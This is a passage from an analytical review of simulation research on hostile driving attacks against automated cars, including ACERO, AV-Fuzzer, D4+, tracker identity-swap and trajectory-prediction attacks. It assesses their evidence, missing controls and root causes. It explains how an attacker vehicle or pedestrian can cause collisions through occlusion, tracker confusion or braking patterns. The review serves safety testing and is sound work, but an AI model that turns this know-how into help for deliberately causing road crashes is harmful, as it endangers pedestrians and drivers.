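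If Autoware hits a pedestrian because it cannot detect pedestrians, the attacker car's manoeuvre is not the cause, which undermines the study's description of these cases as successful attacks. ACERO's guided search would also have been largely wasted on this mission. Generating a manoeuvre for a test on Autoware took 216 seconds on average with guidance and about 4 seconds without it.

However, there are reasons to think the attacker car did make a difference. The main one is that all 17 attacker cars in the simple setting were trucks. If Autoware had been going to hit these people anyway, the type of vehicle would not have mattered, and some of the 17 would have been saloons or SUVs. Song and colleagues also attribute two of the mission's three groups of manoeuvres to blocked vision, which requires something to be in the way.

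The comparison is also weak. In 100 cases, the unguided search could succeed "about as often" as the guided search even if their underlying success rates differed substantially. At the guided search's rate of 3.4%, the expected number of successes in 100 cases is three or four, and anything from one to seven would be unsurprising. If guidance tripled the success rate, the unguided search would be expected to succeed about once, and 100 cases are too few to distinguish reliably between one success and three.

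Autoware probably detected pedestrians some of the time, because 483 of the 500 guided searches in the simple setting failed. If it could never detect them, the pedestrian must have stayed out of the car's way in all 483.

In the simple setting, having a large vehicle near the victim car may have mattered much more than exactly how that vehicle moved, which could explain the results for both the trucks and the unguided search. A truck driving almost at random will sometimes come between the victim car and a pedestrian. If this explanation is right, an ordinary delivery driver could create the same danger without meaning to, and a program that searches for precise steering and pedal commands would add little. This is only an inference from the published counts, but it fits them better than the idea that the attacker car was irrelevant.

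*DriveFuzz* provides some independent evidence that Autoware could fail without a hostile driver. In its tests, Autoware missed small objects on the road when combining LiDAR and camera data, and its planner failed to stop for vehicles or pedestrians that moved into the car's path at very close range, even though Autoware had detected them. Neither fault quite matches Song and colleagues' explanation. The missed objects were much shorter than a standing adult, and braking may come too late anyway when someone appears right in front of the bumper.

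In the tests, Autoware 1.14.0 without automatic emergency braking (AEB) hit a pedestrian or cyclist in 28 of 1,000 deliberately difficult simulations. This matters for safety whatever the attacker car contributed. In the simple setting, the attacker car probably contributed, at least by being large. Neither setting provides good evidence that ACERO's particular manoeuvres caused the collisions.

### The control run that would settle it

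The experiments did not include a simple control run of the same scene without the attacker car. If the victim car still hits the pedestrian in that run, the attacker car was not needed to cause the collision.

The attacker car was still on the road in the unguided search, so that search shows only whether choosing the commands carefully made a difference. This test is still needed to show whether the attacker car itself made a difference.

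Song and colleagues did make this check for one case study, in which Autoware drove into a stopped police car. When they removed the attacker car, Autoware stopped in time. They do not report a similar check for any of the collisions with pedestrians or cyclists.

Other researchers have used an empty road or an absent adversary as a baseline. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares how the victim cars drive with and without an adversary. *DriveFuzz* first has the driving software complete each of its 40 starting scenarios with no other road users, which rules out routes that the car cannot drive. A baseline for ACERO's pedestrian mission would have to keep the pedestrian and remove only the attacker car.

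A second control would keep the attacker vehicle but have it drive normally, for example by holding its lane and speed. If the victim car still hit the pedestrian just as often, the collisions would be due to the attacker vehicle's presence rather than its manoeuvres. This control would be particularly informative for the 17 cases with trucks.

One run of each control would not be enough, because identical runs in CARLA can vary so much. Foster, Hierons and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* that CARLA's pedestrians move at random even when the simulation starts from the same random seed.

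A single control run could be seriously misleading. Suppose that Autoware hits the pedestrian in 3% of runs purely by chance, whatever the attacker car does. If a researcher takes the runs that ended in a collision and repeats each one once without the attacker car, about 97% of the repeats will end safely. Removing the attacker car will seem to have prevented nearly all the collisions, even though it had no effect. The solution is to rerun the original manoeuvre as well, and compare the new runs with and without the attacker car. The same caution applies to the check with the police car, since Song and colleagues do not say how many times they repeated it. However, they also traced that error through the software's logs, which makes their explanation more convincing.

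Foster and colleagues describe a suitable way to analyse such tests. The tester specifies a treatment, an outcome and the treatment's expected effect. Here the treatment would be the presence of the attacker vehicle, and the outcome would be a collision with the pedestrian. The tester then estimates the effect from many runs and counts it as real only if the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The method can also estimate how another factor changes this effect, such as whether the attacker vehicle has a larger effect when it is a truck.

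The researchers also note that CARLA cannot place a pedestrian at a spot that is already occupied, and does not record how many pedestrians it placed. A run in which the pedestrian never appeared would therefore look like one in which the car drove safely. The researchers would need to confirm that the pedestrian was present in every run, and that removing the attacker car had changed nothing else.

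None of this would take much computing. Repeating each of the 29 collisions 20 times in each of three versions (with the original manoeuvre, with the attacker vehicle driving normally and with no attacker vehicle) would require 1,740 runs. Replaying an attack on Autoware took the researchers about 325 seconds, so the runs would take a little over two days on their three desktop computers.

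## Why does the victim car fail to avoid the person?

Four of the ACERO researchers examined the driving logs by hand to find out why the victim car had failed. Song and colleagues assigned one root cause to each of the 28 groups of similar manoeuvres. They classed the cause as blocked vision if the perception module never detected the obstacle, or detected it only when the time to collision (TTC) was about one second. They classed it as a perception error if nothing blocked the sensors but the software misclassified an object, lost track of it or predicted the wrong path for it, and as a planning error if the sensors and the perception module both worked but the car still crashed.

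| Mission | Software | Blocked vision | Perception error | Planning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StayLane | openpilot | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| FollowCar | openpilot | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| ReactSO (static obstacles) | Autoware | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReactLC (cut-ins) | Autoware | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| ReactEV (oncoming vehicles) | Autoware | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| ReactMO (pedestrians, cyclists, animals) | Autoware | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 13 | 10 | 5 |

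Two of the three groups of pedestrian collisions result from blocked vision, and the third results from a perception error. The researchers found no planning errors in the pedestrian mission.

These are counts of groups, and the largest group holds 17 of the mission's 29 breaches. Song and colleagues do not say which group had the perception error. The largest group involved only trucks, which suggests blocked vision, but the tracker's failure in the unguided search suggests a perception error. Blocked vision could explain from 12 to 28 of the breaches, depending on which group had the perception error.

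The test for blocked vision is also rather loose. It relies on what the perception module reported, so a person the software missed in plain view would count as hidden too. The researchers presumably also checked whether the sensors had a clear view, since their definition of a perception error requires one.

### The car sees the person too late

Take again a car driving at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) that needs half a second to react, with brakes that slow it by 6 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is

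$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 5 + 8.3 = 13.3 \text{ metres}$$

where *v* is the speed, *t<sub>r</sub>* the reaction time and *a* the braking. If the person comes into view at a shorter distance *d*, the car hits them at a speed of

$$v_{\text{hit}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a\,(d - v\,t_r)}$$

unless *d* is less than 5 metres, in which case the car has not even begun to brake. The numbers are invented, but they are reasonable for a city street.

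| Distance at which the person comes into view | TTC at that moment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 2.0 s | The car stops 6.7 m short |
| 13.3 m | 1.33 s | The car just stops in time |
| 12 m | 1.2 s | Hits the person at 14 km/h |
| 10 m | 1.0 s | Hits the person at 23 km/h |
| 8 m | 0.8 s | Hits the person at 29 km/h |
| 5 m | 0.5 s | Hits the person at 36 km/h |

The car takes only a third of a second to get from 13.3 metres to 10 metres. If another vehicle hides the person for a third of a second past the last moment at which the car could stop in time, the car hits them at 23 km/h. An attacker therefore needs to block the view only briefly. In the crash at the bend, Song and colleagues estimate that the attacker car blocked openpilot's view for about one second.

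Stopping distance also depends heavily on speed. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the same car needs 26 metres to stop, almost twice as far.

How much a vehicle hides depends on its size and how close it is to the camera. A vehicle of width *w* at distance *L* hides a strip of width *wD*/*L* at a greater distance *D*. For example, a truck 2.5 metres wide and 10 metres ahead hides a strip 5 metres wide 20 metres away. At 5 metres ahead, the truck would hide a strip 10 metres wide. ACERO's tie-break, which favours commands that bring the attacker car closer to the victim car, therefore tends to enlarge the hidden area. The hidden person will usually be off to one side, since the vehicle hiding them would reach them first if it were driving straight towards them.

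Height may explain why trucks did so much better than saloons in the simple setting. Suppose a sensor on the victim car's roof is 2.3 metres above the road, and the far end of a saloon's roof is 12 metres ahead and 1.5 metres high. The top 40 centimetres of a 1.7-metre-tall adult standing 15 metres from the sensor would be visible over the saloon. A truck 3 metres high would hide the whole person. It is unclear whether Autoware would recognise a person from only the head and shoulders. A child behind the saloon would be completely hidden.

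Glare can also hide an object from a camera. In one of Song and colleagues' case studies, openpilot was driving on a wet highway with the sun overhead, and sunlight reflecting off the road left bright white patches in the camera image. The attacker car cut in through one of these patches, so openpilot did not detect it until it was close. Openpilot then steered left and hit the barrier at high speed. When the researchers replayed the manoeuvre in other conditions, it worked only on a wet, reflective road with the sun overhead and not behind the victim car. Glare could presumably hide a pedestrian too, but the researchers ran pedestrian tests only with Autoware, which can also use LiDAR.

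### The car confuses one road user with another

A car can also detect everyone on the road but misjudge what they are doing. Zhang and colleagues explain in their survey of sensor attacks that tracking can turn an intermittent error into a continuous one. Prediction extends an error about an object's current position into the next few seconds, so a mistake about a fairly distant object can become a mistake about what will be right in front of the car.

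In Song and colleagues' case of the stopped police car, for example, the attacker car feinted towards the victim car's lane and then passed close to the police car. Autoware correctly detected both vehicles, and it predicted from the feint that the attacker car would turn right. But as the attacker car passed the police car, the prediction module transferred this predicted path to the police car. Autoware didn't brake because it predicted that the police car would turn right and clear the road. Song and colleagues count this as a perception error because their category includes wrong predictions.

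*Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) shows that one pedestrian can deliberately cause a similar confusion, making a tracker mix up two people just by moving in a certain way.

Most trackers of this kind work the same way. In every camera frame, a detector draws a box around each road user. The tracker keeps a numbered record of each road user and forecasts where their box will be in the next frame, usually with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements. In this use, the filter assumes that people keep moving steadily. The tracker then matches the new boxes to the forecasts so that the total mismatch is as small as possible.

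The attack exploits the fact that the tracker minimises the total. Suppose that person A is the attacker and person B is an ordinary pedestrian. The tracker swaps their identities if

$$d(A, \hat{B}) + d(B, \hat{A}) < d(A, \hat{A}) + d(B, \hat{B})$$

where *d* is the mismatch between a box and a forecast, and a hat marks the forecast for that person. A sudden change of speed makes the forecast for A wrong. If A is close to B at the time, the wrong forecast may fit B better than it fits A.

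This example uses invented numbers, and distances along a pavement in place of boxes. The tracker forecasts A at 5.5 metres and B at 4.8 metres. But A has slowed abruptly and is at 4.0 metres, while B is at 5.0 metres. The correct matching has a total mismatch of 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.7 metres. The swapped matching's total is only 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 metres, so the tracker selects it. From then on, it attributes A's past movements to B.

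Forecasting pedestrian B's path from pedestrian A's history could be dangerous if A has been walking along the pavement and B is about to step into the road. The prediction module might conclude that B will stay on the pavement.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack in CARLA, with 100 random starting arrangements for each scenario. In two scenarios the camera was on a self-driving car, and the pedestrians were either crossing in front of it or walking alongside the road. The attack always worked against SORT, the simple tracker it was designed for. Against five newer trackers, the same movements worked 45% to 85% of the time in these two scenarios. When two similar-looking pedestrians crossed paths at random, those five trackers mixed them up 2% to 16% of the time.

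The attack was also tested with real people in an empty car park, filmed from the front of a Toyota Prius. The attacker could not calculate the best movement in real time, so they followed a simple rule about when to speed up or slow down. This worked in up to 45% of attempts when the two people wore similar clothes and up to 40% when they did not. Results depended heavily on the tracker. The attack misled StrongSORT, the most robust tracker, in 15% of attempts in one scenario with similar clothes and never in the other driving tests. The real tests also had an easier standard for success, because the tracker only had to give one person's identity to the other, whereas in simulation the two identities had to stay swapped.

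These experiments show that movement alone can mislead a tracker, but they provide little evidence of how often a car would hit someone as a result. No car made any driving decisions, and an attack counted as successful if the tracker swapped identities. The simulated tracker received perfect bounding boxes directly from CARLA, and the system had no LiDAR depth data.

Wang and colleagues also assume that the attacker and the target are the same kind of object and about the same size. This seriously limits manoeuvre attacks on pedestrians, because a car and a person look very different to a detector. An attacker car is more likely to swap identities with another vehicle, as in the police car example. The attacker could still endanger a pedestrian indirectly, for instance if the victim car misjudged a vehicle and swerved, but neither study demonstrates this.

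### The car predicts the wrong path

Even if the tracker never confuses one road user with another, the prediction module can mispredict where they will go. Most prediction modules are neural networks that take the positions of nearby road users over the last few seconds and forecast their positions over the next few. An attacker can drive in a way that looks normal but causes a bad forecast.

Researchers published two influential attacks of this kind in 2022. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues shifted one car's past positions in recorded drives by up to a metre, searching for the shifts that made the forecast as wrong as possible. Across ten combinations of prediction models and datasets, the average prediction error rose by 167%, and 62.2% of the attacks moved the forecast sideways or lengthways by more than half the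 width of a lane.

In Zhang and colleagues' main example, a car drives straight ahead next to the victim car but varies its path slightly. The victim car's prediction module forecasts that the other car is about to change lanes, so the victim car brakes hard to let it in. Zhang and colleagues calculate a deceleration of 12 metres per second squared, above the limit the driving software sets for normal driving. They reproduced the attack on Apollo 6.0 in the LGSVL simulator.

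Keeping the forecast wrong for several seconds is harder than making it wrong once. On one of the datasets, 53.6% of attacks on a single forecast caused a deviation of more than half a lane width, but only 22% did when the attacker had to mislead every forecast for three seconds. A planner updates its decisions many times in that time, so a brief error may not matter much.

The lane-change example also makes the victim car too cautious. Braking could cause a rear-end collision, but it would make a pedestrian in front of the car safer. To make the car hit a pedestrian by manipulating only its predictions, the attacker would probably have to make it predict that the pedestrian will stay out of its way.

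Many prediction models take into account how road users affect each other, for example when one car slows down for another, so an attacker can change the forecast for someone else. *AdvDO*, by Cao, Xiao and colleagues, illustrates this with an attacker whose path makes the model predict that a third car will turn left when it will actually turn right, and the victim car crashes. In simulations where the victim car acted on the forecasts, the attack led it to drive off the road or collide with other vehicles. An attacker could in principle distort the forecast for a pedestrian in the same way, but the published example involves a car.

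A real car might not be able to drive the paths in these early attacks. Cao and colleagues criticise Zhang and colleagues for basing their physical limits on statistics from the recorded data. In one popular dataset, the highest recorded acceleration is over 20 metres per second squared, about twice what a top sports car can manage. Cao and colleagues instead changed the acceleration and steering that produce the path, then calculated the positions with a simple physical model of a car.

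Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) identified a further problem with earlier attacks, which changed only the attacker's past driving. Suppose the attacker wants to turn left at a junction while making the victim car predict that they will go straight on. The search may find a past path that produces this forecast but leaves the attacker going too fast to turn. The attacker then has to go straight on, which makes the forecast correct. To prevent this, Schumann and colleagues altered the attacker's past and future driving together, and required the whole path to stay close to the original manoeuvre.

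Several versions of the attack were tested on Trajectron++, a well-known prediction model, using 1,024 left turns that people had made in a driving simulator. The model forecast the next 1.2 seconds. This table compares attacks designed to maximise the average error.

| What the attack changed | Average prediction error | Average acceleration or braking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 m | 0.5 m/s² |
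| Past positions | 4.05 m | 53.4 m/s² |
| Past positions, with Zhang and colleagues' limits | 3.07 m | 49.4 m/s² |
| Past acceleration and steering | 1.03 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Past and future acceleration and steering, with limits on both | 0.25 m | 0.9 m/s² |

The position-based attacks have severe effects only when they use accelerations of about five times gravity and turns tighter than any car can make. When the researchers required a drivable path that still led to the intended turn, the error only about doubled, to 25 centimetres, which is small compared with a lane 3.5 metres wide.

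The comparison is a bit unfair to Zhang and colleagues, who mostly used data with two readings per second, while Schumann and colleagues used ten. A path that wobbles by 10 centimetres between readings implies an acceleration of around 10 metres per second squared at ten readings per second, but only about 0.4 at two. Errors also tend to grow when forecasts are longer than 1.2 seconds. Even so, the results suggest that an attacker who has to drive a real car can mislead a prediction model much less than the early figures imply.

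Schumann and colleagues also introduced an attack in which the attacker's path leads to a collision with the victim car, but the model forecasts no collision. About 72% of the paths based on acceleration and steering were on a collision course. However, the search changed the attacker's past path by at most 5 to 7 centimetres on average, and it put no limit on how far the future path could stray from the original. The model therefore received almost the same input as in the original drive and made almost the same forecast. The result may mostly reflect that a driver can turn into someone's path after the forecast, which no model could predict. The collision also involves the attacker's car, which ACERO's rules forbid.

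None of these prediction studies measured how often a car hit a pedestrian. They make it plausible that an attacker car could cause such a collision by distorting the victim car's forecast, but ACERO's results support this only weakly. At most one of its three pedestrian groups involved a wrong prediction, and Song and colleagues do not say whether that group's error was a wrong prediction, a wrong label or a lost track.

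### The car knows about the danger and does not avoid it

Finally, the car may have the right information but make a bad decision. All five planning errors ACERO found occurred in Autoware, and three came from a single setting.

Autoware's planner can respond to an obstacle by stopping or by slowing down. The parameter *deceleration_range* controls slowing down, and at its default value of zero, the planner does not check for obstacles that it should slow down for. The victim car could therefore fail to react when a vehicle ahead braked hard, even though it had detected the vehicle correctly. When Song and colleagues changed the value to 3 and replayed the manoeuvre from the static-obstacle mission, the victim car reacted correctly and did not crash.

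When the researchers changed only this setting, the crash no longer happened, which is the clearest causal evidence in their root-cause analysis. It also shows that an attack that seems sophisticated can depend on an ordinary mistake. But none of the affected groups belongs to the pedestrian mission, so there is no evidence that the setting caused any of the pedestrian collisions.

Autoware's planner may have handled pedestrians badly even though Song and colleagues recorded no planning errors in the pedestrian mission. They gave each group a single cause, and they looked for planning errors only when the sensors and perception had worked. If a truck hid the pedestrian and the planner also reacted badly, they would have recorded only the blocked vision.

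### Could the car still have avoided the person?

*OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate these two problems. Its program takes recordings of real traffic and adds a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle that starts out hidden behind something. The tester chooses when the hidden road user will come into view and when it would reach the car. The time between the two is the reaction window. At least 90% of the valid scenes the program generated matched both requested times to within 0.2 seconds.

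Ma and colleagues describe two earlier programs that also generate scenes with hidden road users. OCC-Gen adds a vehicle on a conflicting path and an object that hides it, then keeps the scenes in which the car crashes but would not have crashed with a clear view. HC-MTS searches for the worst path that a person could take out of a hidden area. Neither program lets the tester set both times, so it is hard to compare the same encounter with an earlier or later warning.

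For each scene, OnCue also checks whether the car could have avoided the collision. It tries up to 1,316 combinations of braking, accelerating and steering from the moment the hidden road user appears. If none is safe, it tries them again from the moment the road user would have become visible without the obstruction. The tester can then see whether the car could have reacted in time or would have needed to anticipate the danger.

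The researchers first applied OCC-Gen's standard to 515 scenes, using a planner called PDM-Closed, which compares several possible paths and picks the best. In 56 scenes, the car crashed when the road user was hidden but not when the car had a clear view. In 35 of those 56, the car could still have avoided the collision after the road user appeared, so the obstruction alone doesn't explain those crashes.

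This planner crashed much more often when the reaction window was short. In matched scenes with cyclists, it crashed 59.1% of the time with a one-second window and 5.5% with a three-second window. The drop was almost as large (52 percentage points) in situations where a safe manoeuvre existed for every window, so with a short warning the planner often failed to find a safe option that was available. The cyclist also had to move faster when the window was shorter, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the window.

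LatentDriver, a planner that learned to drive from data, instead crashed more often with a longer window. In 29 situations with cyclists, it avoided a collision with a one-second window but crashed with a three-second one. It was driving about a second ahead of the reference car that the researchers used to time the scene, so with the one-second window it had probably passed before the cyclist arrived. With three seconds of warning, it typically did not brake. A low number of collisions can therefore reflect lucky timing, which could also explain some of the ACERO runs in which nobody was hurt.

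Ma and colleagues also tested several planners on 61 scenes with pedestrians in which the car needed to see the person earlier to avoid them. Two of the planners were versions of a simple rule-based driver that adjusts its speed to the traffic ahead.

| Planner | Collisions with the pedestrian hidden | Collisions with an unobstructed view |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based driver | 100% | 7.2% |
| Slower rule-based driver | 11.6% | 3.1% |
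| PDM-Closed | 83.8% | 53.5% |
| LatentDriver | 73.9% | 73.9% |

The obstruction explains nearly all of the ordinary rule-based driver's collisions. Driving more slowly prevented most of them, as the stopping-distance calculation suggests. The obstruction explains a little over a third of PDM-Closed's collisions and apparently none of LatentDriver's. Ma and colleagues think this is because LatentDriver receives information only about objects in a rectangle around the car, which may leave out a pedestrian the sensors can detect.

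OnCue has limitations. Its check for safe manoeuvres is given everyone else's future movements, which a real driver would not know, and it reacts instantly. OnCue partly addresses this by adding a delay to 484 scenes in which the car could avoid the collision by reacting. With a half-second delay, the collision was still avoidable in 78% of them. The planners also received lists of objects instead of camera images, so the tests did not include perception errors. The vehicles that hid the pedestrians followed recorded paths, whereas an attacker car could change its position in response to the victim car.

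Song and colleagues did not check whether the victim car could still have avoided the pedestrian after detecting them. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second detected the pedestrian one second before impact, it could not have stopped in time, but it might have been able to steer around them. A better planner might therefore have prevented some of the collisions that the study attributed to blocked vision.

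## What have other studies of hostile driving shown?

Several other studies have used simulators to search for driving that makes an automated car crash. They confirm that one car can make another crash without touching it, and some handle cause and blame more carefully than ACERO does. But nearly all involve only vehicles, so they provide little evidence about pedestrians.

### Training a car to make another one fail

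Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated attacker cars by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In this method, called FailMaker, each attacker car receives the reward

$$r = r_{\text{personal}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{adversarial}}$$

In FailMaker, the attacker car earns a personal reward for driving quickly and close to the centre of the road, and an adversarial reward for making the victim car fail. The parameter α sets the balance between the two. The attacker loses personal reward if it crashes, which discourages it from being part of the collision. ACERO is stricter and rejects any command that makes the attacker car crash. FailMaker's rewards also don't account for traffic laws.

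The victim car followed a set route along a two-lane, one-way coastal road in Microsoft's AirSim simulator. It used simple rules to keep its distance from other cars. Every car had the exact positions of the others, so there were no perception errors. The victim car failed if it had an accident or arrived very late.

| How the attacker car was trained | Victim car failed | Attacker car failed |
|---|---|---|
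| Personal reward only | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Adversarial reward only | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Both rewards, basic training | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Both rewards, full FailMaker method | 78.1% | 2.8% |

Each row covers 1,000 test runs with one attacker car. With two attacker cars, the full method made the victim car fail 84.5% of the time.

The first row is a type of control that ACERO's pedestrian tests lack. The victim car rarely failed near a car whose only aim was to drive well, so the hostile training must have caused most of the failures in the last row. With only the adversarial reward, the attacker car learned to ram the victim car.

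Combining the two rewards achieved little until Wachi changed how the attacker car learned from them. The full method gives most of the adversarial reward to actions the attacker car took when it was close to the victim car. It also stores failed and successful runs separately and trains on both, because failures are rare at first and would otherwise have little influence on training. When there are several attacker cars, the program reruns each failure with only some of them present to find which ones were needed to cause it.

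In one of Wachi's examples, the victim car hits a rock, while the attacker car touches neither the victim car nor any obstacle. This is a manoeuvre attack, although Wachi does not use the term. The 78.1% failure rate includes late arrivals, and Wachi does not say how many of the failures were collisions. The tests did not include pedestrians, and Wachi lists adding them as future work.

### Searching for mistakes by Apollo

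*AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested a complete driving system, Apollo 3.5, in the LGSVL simulator. Its aim was to find defects, so the program did not have to protect the surrounding cars. It could make these cars change speed, keep their lane or change lanes, but could not control their steering more finely.

AV-Fuzzer uses a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. It starts with random scenarios, each a list of manoeuvres for the surrounding cars. It runs them all, favours the most dangerous, and creates new scenarios by changing single manoeuvres or swapping cars between scenarios. When it finds a near miss, it searches more closely around that scenario. If it stops making progress, it restarts with scenarios unlike any it has tried.

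The program measures danger by

$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}}$$

where *d*<sub>safe</sub> is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and *d*<sub>stop</sub> is how far it would travel before stopping under comfortable braking. For example, a car at 10 metres per second that brakes comfortably at 3 metres per second squared needs 16.7 metres to stop. If there is an obstacle 20 metres ahead, δ is +3.3 metres, and at 12 metres it is −4.7. (These numbers are invented.) Like ACERO's robustness score, δ lets the program recognise a near miss as progress.

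In 20 hours of simulation, split between a freeway and a city road, AV-Fuzzer found 13 scenarios in which Apollo crashed. A method based on reinforcement learning found five in the same time, and random search found one. Li and colleagues sorted the 13 crashes into five types. Another 180 hours of searching produced 46 more crashes but no new types, which suggests that AV-Fuzzer had already found most of the types it could find on those two roads.

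The researchers wanted only crashes that were Apollo's fault, so they used two rules: the car must keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead and yield to vehicles that have the right of way. In one example, another car overtakes and cuts in closely, and Apollo runs into the back of it. Apollo detected the car but did not predict that it would cut in. Li and colleagues argue that a human driver would usually have noticed the signs earlier and slowed down, and they cite a similar real crash reported by the company Pony.ai. This is plausible, but they do not test it with a model of a human driver in the same scene.

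Song and colleagues compared ACERO with AV-Fuzzer and concluded that AV-Fuzzer finds seven of the 28 groups of manoeuvres that ACERO found. This comparison understates AV-Fuzzer's performance, because AV-Fuzzer supports only two of ACERO's seven missions, following a car and responding to a cut-in. ACERO found 12 groups in those two missions, and AV-Fuzzer finds seven of them, all four of the cut-in groups and three of the eight car-following groups.

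Song and colleagues also do not describe running AV-Fuzzer on openpilot or Autoware. The comparison seems to be based on which manoeuvres AV-Fuzzer's commands could produce. The other 21 groups, including all three pedestrian groups, need either missions it does not support or finer control, such as steering within a lane.

Making a car crash is much easier if the attacker is willing to collide with it. To imitate AV-Fuzzer, the researchers also ran ACERO without its physical constraints in 100 additional test cases. The attacker car and victim car collided 24 times in the car-following mission and 27 times in the cut-in mission. With the constraints, only about 8% of searches in these missions had succeeded in the simple setting.

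### Rear-end crashes in a line of cars

Studies involving Alvaro Cardenas have kept this restriction while gradually giving the attacker more freedom. The first was *Fuzzing malicious driving behavior to find vulnerabilities in collision avoidance systems*, published by Salgado, Quijano, Fremont and Cardenas in 2022. Its attacker could only brake, and a program searched for the best time, duration and strength of braking. According to Song and colleagues, the program looked for braking that would bring the victim car close to other vehicles while keeping the attacker car away from them, but it did not require the attacker car to obey traffic laws.

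This search found successful attacks on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a set gap behind the car in front. But the later researchers considered braking alone too restrictive. In 2024 they presented D4, in which the attacker could also accelerate but had to follow a fixed pattern. *D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) then let the program choose the pattern.

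They placed four cars in a line on a straight motorway in CARLA. The attacker car led, and three cars with adaptive cruise control followed. The researchers assumed that traffic was too heavy for anyone to change lanes. When a follower is close to the car ahead, its controller sets the acceleration to

$$a = K_p\,(\text{gap} - d) + K_v\,(v_{\text{ahead}} - v)$$

where *d* is the gap it tries to keep, *v* is its speed, and *K<sub>p</sub>* and *K<sub>v</sub>* set how strongly it responds. When the road ahead is clear, it drives at a target speed.

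Each follower responds only to the car directly in front of it, so when the attacker car brakes, the second follower does not react until the first one slows down. The second follower may then have to brake harder than the first, and the braking required can increase towards the back of the line. The attacker car can therefore cause a crash between two of the followers even if the first one stops in time.

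#### A goal in two parts

The attacker wants two of the other cars to crash and wants to avoid being hit. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues write this in metric temporal logic, a notation like ACERO's that can also include time limits:

$$F\big(d_{1,2} \le d_{\text{safe}} \;\vee\; d_{2,3} \le d_{\text{safe}}\big) \;\wedge\; G\big(d_{0,1} > d_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

*F* means "eventually", *G* means "always" and ∨ means "or". The attacker car is number 0 and the followers are numbers 1 to 3, so *d*<sub>1,2</sub> is the distance between the centres of the first two followers. The formula requires that two followers eventually come too close together and the first follower never comes too close to the attacker car.

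The program turns this into a score in the same general way as ACERO, but the attacker wants a high score. "Or" and "eventually" take the highest score, the reverse of "and" and "always". The result is

$$\text{score} = \min\big(d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{followers}},\;\; d_{\text{attacker}} - d_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

where *d*<sub>followers</sub> is the shortest distance between any two neighbouring followers during the run, and *d*<sub>attacker</sub> is the shortest distance between the attacker car and the first follower.

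Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *d*<sub>safe</sub> is 5 metres. If two followers come within 4 metres of each other and the smallest gap behind the attacker car is 8 metres, the score is the lower of 1 and 3, which is 1, and the attack succeeds. If the gap behind the attacker car falls to 4.5 metres, the score is −0.5 and the attack fails, even if the other cars crash. The score therefore rewards keeping the attacker car safe, whereas ACERO discards commands that endanger it.

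#### Fixed and free patterns

The researchers tested two fixed patterns, a persistent one with three adjustable numbers and an intermittent one with six. In the free version, the program chooses a throttle or brake value every few seconds, and a smooth curve fills in the values between, which is meant to make the driving look less suspicious. But the attacker could use full throttle and full braking, which ACERO forbids, and did not have to obey traffic laws.

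They also compared two search methods. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model that predicts the score of manoeuvres it has not tried. It uses the model to choose the next manoeuvre, runs the simulation and updates the model with the result. The cross-entropy method draws manoeuvres from a probability distribution, then shifts the distribution towards the ones that worked best. Neither method needs the score to change smoothly.

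With the fixed patterns, the searches found 778 successful attacks at a target speed of 20 metres per second (72 km/h).

| Pattern and search method | Crashes between followers | Share between the first two followers | Average speed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent, Bayesian | 246 | 63% | 8.9 km/h |
| Persistent, cross-entropy | 185 | 61% | 8.7 km/h |
| Intermittent, Bayesian | 178 | 46% | 6.7 km/h |
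| Intermittent, cross-entropy | 169 | 49% | 5.9 km/h |

The remaining crashes were between the second and third followers, so in many cases the car immediately behind the attacker car was not involved.

The success rate is unclear because Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues say they tested these patterns at gaps of 2 to 9 metres, but report that no attack worked at gaps of 14 metres or more. The speed differences are clearer, and most were small. The worst crash had a difference of 25 km/h, which the researchers consider severe, but the averages suggest that a typical crash was a fairly gentle rear-end collision. At motorway speeds even a small impact could make a driver lose control, but the study did not examine this.

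The researchers tested the free version at gaps of 3 to 15 metres and target speeds of 20, 25 and 30 metres per second. Bayesian optimisation found 1,594 successful attacks when the cars started from rest and 1,840 when they were already at a steady speed. The cross-entropy method found 369 and 869 respectively. If the researchers tested every whole-metre gap, with 100 runs for each combination of gap and speed, Bayesian optimisation succeeded in 41% and 47% of runs, and cross-entropy in 9% and 22%.

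These rates mostly measure how efficiently each method searches. Bayesian optimisation returns to manoeuvres that have already worked, so many of its successes are near-copies of each other. When the researchers examined the settings that produced the most crashes, the successful manoeuvres fell into only two or three groups. The researchers suggest that 100 runs were too few for the cross-entropy method, which explores more widely. This fits the results for the fixed patterns, which had fewer numbers to choose and on which the two methods performed more similarly.

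#### How close the cars were

The biggest limitation is how closely the cars followed each other. The longest gap tested was 15 metres, which a car covers in three quarters of a second at 20 metres per second and in half a second at 30. Drivers in many countries learn to leave a two-second gap, which is 40 metres at 20 metres per second, the lowest of the three speeds tested.

The attacks succeeded least often at gaps of 11 metres or more, so they might rarely work at normal following distances. At gaps of 2 to 4 metres, the car behind hit the attacker's car in all 300 runs that used Bayesian optimisation with the persistent pattern.

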